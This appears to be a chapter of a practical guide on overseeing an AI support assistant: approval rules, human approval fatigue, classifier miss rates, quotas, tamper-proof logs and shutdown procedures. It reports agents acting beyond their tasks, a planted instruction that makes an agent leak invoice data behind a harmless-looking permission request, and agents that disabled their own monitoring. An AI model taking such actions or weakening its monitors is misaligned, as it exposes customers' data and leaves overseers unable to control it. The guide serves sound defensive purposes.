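An employee already sends each reply the support assistant drafts and approves each fix before it is merged. If someone also had to confirm every chat post, comment and search, they would get dozens of requests a day and soon stop reading them. The firm needs a rule for choosing the few actions worth an interruption, and automatic limits for the rest.

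### A rule for choosing approvals

The rule depends on whether the firm can undo an action and whether the effects reach anyone outside the firm.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) ranks actions by how fully they can be undone. Some actions change nothing, and some can be reversed exactly, such as removing a label. Others can only be compensated for, with a correction or a refund, and a few can't even be compensated for. Once an agent has taken an action that can't be reversed exactly, nothing it does later can remove the need for compensation. A firm can only reduce that need beforehand, by redesigning its tools or postponing the action.

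| | Effects stay inside the firm | Effects reach outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can undo or correct it cheaply | Act without asking | Act within a quota, and an employee checks later |
| The firm can't | Make the action reversible, or ask first | Ask first |

For the support assistant, this gives the following decisions.

| Action | Cheap to undo or correct? | Reaches outsiders? | Approval |
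|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft reply | Yes | No | None |
| Posting in a staff channel | Usually, with a correction | No | None |
| Emailing a customer | No | Yes | Each message, unless it uses an approved template |
| Opening a pull request in a private repository | Yes | No | None |
| Merging | Only until the next release | Yes, after the release | Each merge |

The firm has to judge each action by everything that can follow before the next independent decision. For a merge, that includes the release, even though the repository keeps the old version.

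A quota and a check after posting are enough for comments on public pull requests. Outsiders can see these comments immediately, but the agent writes them in sessions that contain no private information, and an employee can correct a mistaken comment.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure or over what period. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

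A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. That could help explain the low overall refusal rate, but it explains the decline during a session less well. The decline also matches what people report about themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and a third of respondents admitted they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

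Some users let the agent act without asking for their approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined, and users had done this in 80 of them.

People also approve too much in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals were fairly harmless, such as letting the assistant phone the airport, but 12 of 34 people let it read private messages.

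Another group in the study could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action. A standing rule helps only if it allows or blocks an action without asking, so the support lead should choose "allow" or "never" wherever possible.

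### What an automatic checker misses

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has fetched, so neither can mislead it. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower step reconsiders anything the filter flags.

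| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes nearly all the unnecessary interruptions but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

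Vague requests make the classifier much less reliable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with requests that left the target or the risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. This is partly because the classifier never checks edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. But it also missed 70% of the actions that went too far among those it did check. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous requests.

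Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. The testers did far worse, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may not have been trying hard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The invented firm could use a classifier as an extra check on internal actions and save its employees' attention for customer emails and merges.

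### What the approver needs to see

A request for permission can look harmless even when the action would break the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

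Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
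| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the consequence statement is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best presentation, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

The exact text of a command may not be enough to show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" differently. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container and shows a model what happened. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state. In tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared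 with at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. It turns off network access during the trial because it can't reverse effects outside the container. Sending an email can't be tested this way, so the approver has to see the email itself.

At the invented firm, the approval screen for a customer email shows:

- the exact recipient, and whether the customer has written from that address before
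- the full text and any attachments, as the customer will receive them
- the customer's message or employee's request that started the work
- the other messages, threads and code that the assistant read
- a note that the firm can't recall the email

The harness fills in this screen from its own records, because a hidden instruction could influence the model's summary. If the text or recipient changes after approval, the employee has to approve it again. The employee can reject either the wording or the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. Without that distinction, the assistant might respond to a rejected refund offer by rewording it.

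Checking the 28 drafts in a typical day takes about 15 minutes, at 33 seconds each. Real replies may take longer, but one person can still read that many carefully. If the firm also required approval for 300 searches, posts and comments, checking would take almost three hours more.

### Limits that need no approver

Checking actions one at a time can miss the harm they do together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) found that total risk reached as much as 48 times the limit even though every action had passed its own check. A cumulative budget kept the total within the limit as long as the system had estimated each action's risk correctly.

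An hourly quota is a simple budget of this kind. Suppose the firm has started letting the assistant send template replies. At 6 pm a fault makes it answer old messages again and again, one every five seconds. The support lead notices at 8 am, 14 hours later. Without a quota, the assistant has sent

12 × 60 × 14 = 10,080 messages,

or about four replies to each of the 2,500 recent messages in the mailbox.

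| Limit | Messages sent before the fault ends |
|---|---|
| None | 10,080 |
| 200 a day | 400, half of them after midnight |
| 10 an hour | 140 |
| 10 an hour, and an alarm that gets someone to stop the assistant within 20 minutes | 10 |

The fault uses up the hourly quota in less than a minute, so reaching the quota is also a good alarm. Silverlock warns that limits designed for people may react too slowly to an agent. The sending program itself therefore has to refuse the eleventh message, because a report of unusual activity might arrive only after hundreds more have been sent.

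A quota of ten replies an hour is plenty for a mailbox that receives 28 messages a day. But during an outage, 300 customers might write within an hour, and most would wait for an acknowledgement unless an employee raised the quota. The templates prevent a single message from disclosing a password, which a quota can't do.

Delaying messages gives the firm time to cancel them. The program could hold every message for 15 minutes and pause the queue whenever the assistant reaches its quota. In the example, the queue would pause before any of the ten messages reached a customer. Without an automatic pause, a delay helps only if someone is watching the queue.

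Soft deletion does the same for mail. If the firm ever lets the assistant remove duplicates, a small program can move them to a folder that only an employee can empty. The 400 complaints titled "Export problem" would then be easy to restore. Restricting recipients limits who sees a mistake. The daily summary, for example, can go only to the support lead.

### Logs outside the agent's reach

The firm can stop or repair only the damage it notices. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers a report by OpenAI that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. An agent must therefore not be able to write to its own logs or permission settings.

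At the invented firm, the harness sends its records to a separate log service with a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The model has no tool that reaches the service. The harness runs an action only after the service confirms the record. The assistant therefore stops working when the log service fails, but nobody can hide an action by breaking the log.

Each record contains:

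- the session, its template and the person or event that started it
- the account the assistant used
- the action, and whether it read, created, changed or deleted something
- the mailbox, channel, repository or recipient involved
- the decision to allow or refuse the action, with the name of any approver
- the result

The difference between reading and changing matters in an investigation because an agent that read 10,000 messages may have disclosed them, while one that changed them has damaged the firm's records. Silverlock also advises against relying on the model's account of what it did, because the text that misled the model can distort that account too. The log doesn't need the full text of each message, which would make it a second copy of the mailbox that someone could steal.

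The log also separates the assistant's mail from employees' mail. If the shared support address sends a message at 3 am that isn't in the log and that no employee can account for, someone may have stolen a token. The firm sets alarms for repeated refused calls and unusually heavy reading, which a quota on sending doesn't detect.

### Shutting the assistant down

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A stolen token still works after the firm stops the harness, and revoking the tokens doesn't stop a build that the assistant has already started on GitHub.

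The administrator therefore writes down an order for emergencies:

1. Stop the harness and the queue of outgoing messages.
2. Revoke the mail tokens. They expose customers' messages, and Gmail would accept a message sent with the drafting token.
3. Suspend the GitHub app and delete its private key, so that nobody can use the key to get another one-hour token.
4. Revoke the Slack bot's token and replace the webhook address. These come last because only staff can see the channels involved.
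5. Try each old credential to confirm that it fails, then look for work still in progress.

The administrator should change the order if the log shows where the harm is happening. For example, if the assistant is publishing something harmful on GitHub, the administrator should deal with GitHub first. A script could make all the changes within seconds, but someone still has to check that they worked.

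The last step, which is easy to forget, is to check what the assistant left behind. Drafts it saved before the shutdown are still in the mailbox, and an employee who hasn't heard about the fault might send one. The firm also has to check open pull requests, running builds and any workflows that the assistant's posts triggered.

Anthropic recommends preparing three levels of shutdown in advance: turning off one connection's write actions, removing access for one group of users, and disabling every connection. If the assistant's drafts quote the wrong refund deadline, the firm can turn off drafting and leave code review running. If an attacker may be involved, the firm should disable every connection until it knows what the attacker could reach.

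### What the firm can't recall

| What happened | What the firm can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A customer received a wrong email | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on it |
| Staff saw a false post | Remove it and post a correction | Some may miss the correction |
| A public comment quoted private text | Delete the comment | Other people may have copies |
| An outsider received a password or key | Replace it | Anything the outsider did before then |
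| An outsider received a customer's complaint | Tell the customer what leaked | The outsider still has it |

A firm can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's complaint. It can at least use the log to find which customers to contact. Without the log, it might have to warn everyone whose messages the assistant could read.

OpenAI advises companies to decide in advance what must happen before an agent resumes work, and to rehearse their response to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The rehearsal can use an invented customer and a message containing a harmless planted instruction. The administrator measures the time from the first alarm until the last credential stops working. If that takes 40 minutes, an agent limited to ten messages an hour could send as many as 20, because the 40 minutes may fall across two clock hours. If 20 wrong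 emails would be too many, the firm has to lower the quota or respond faster.
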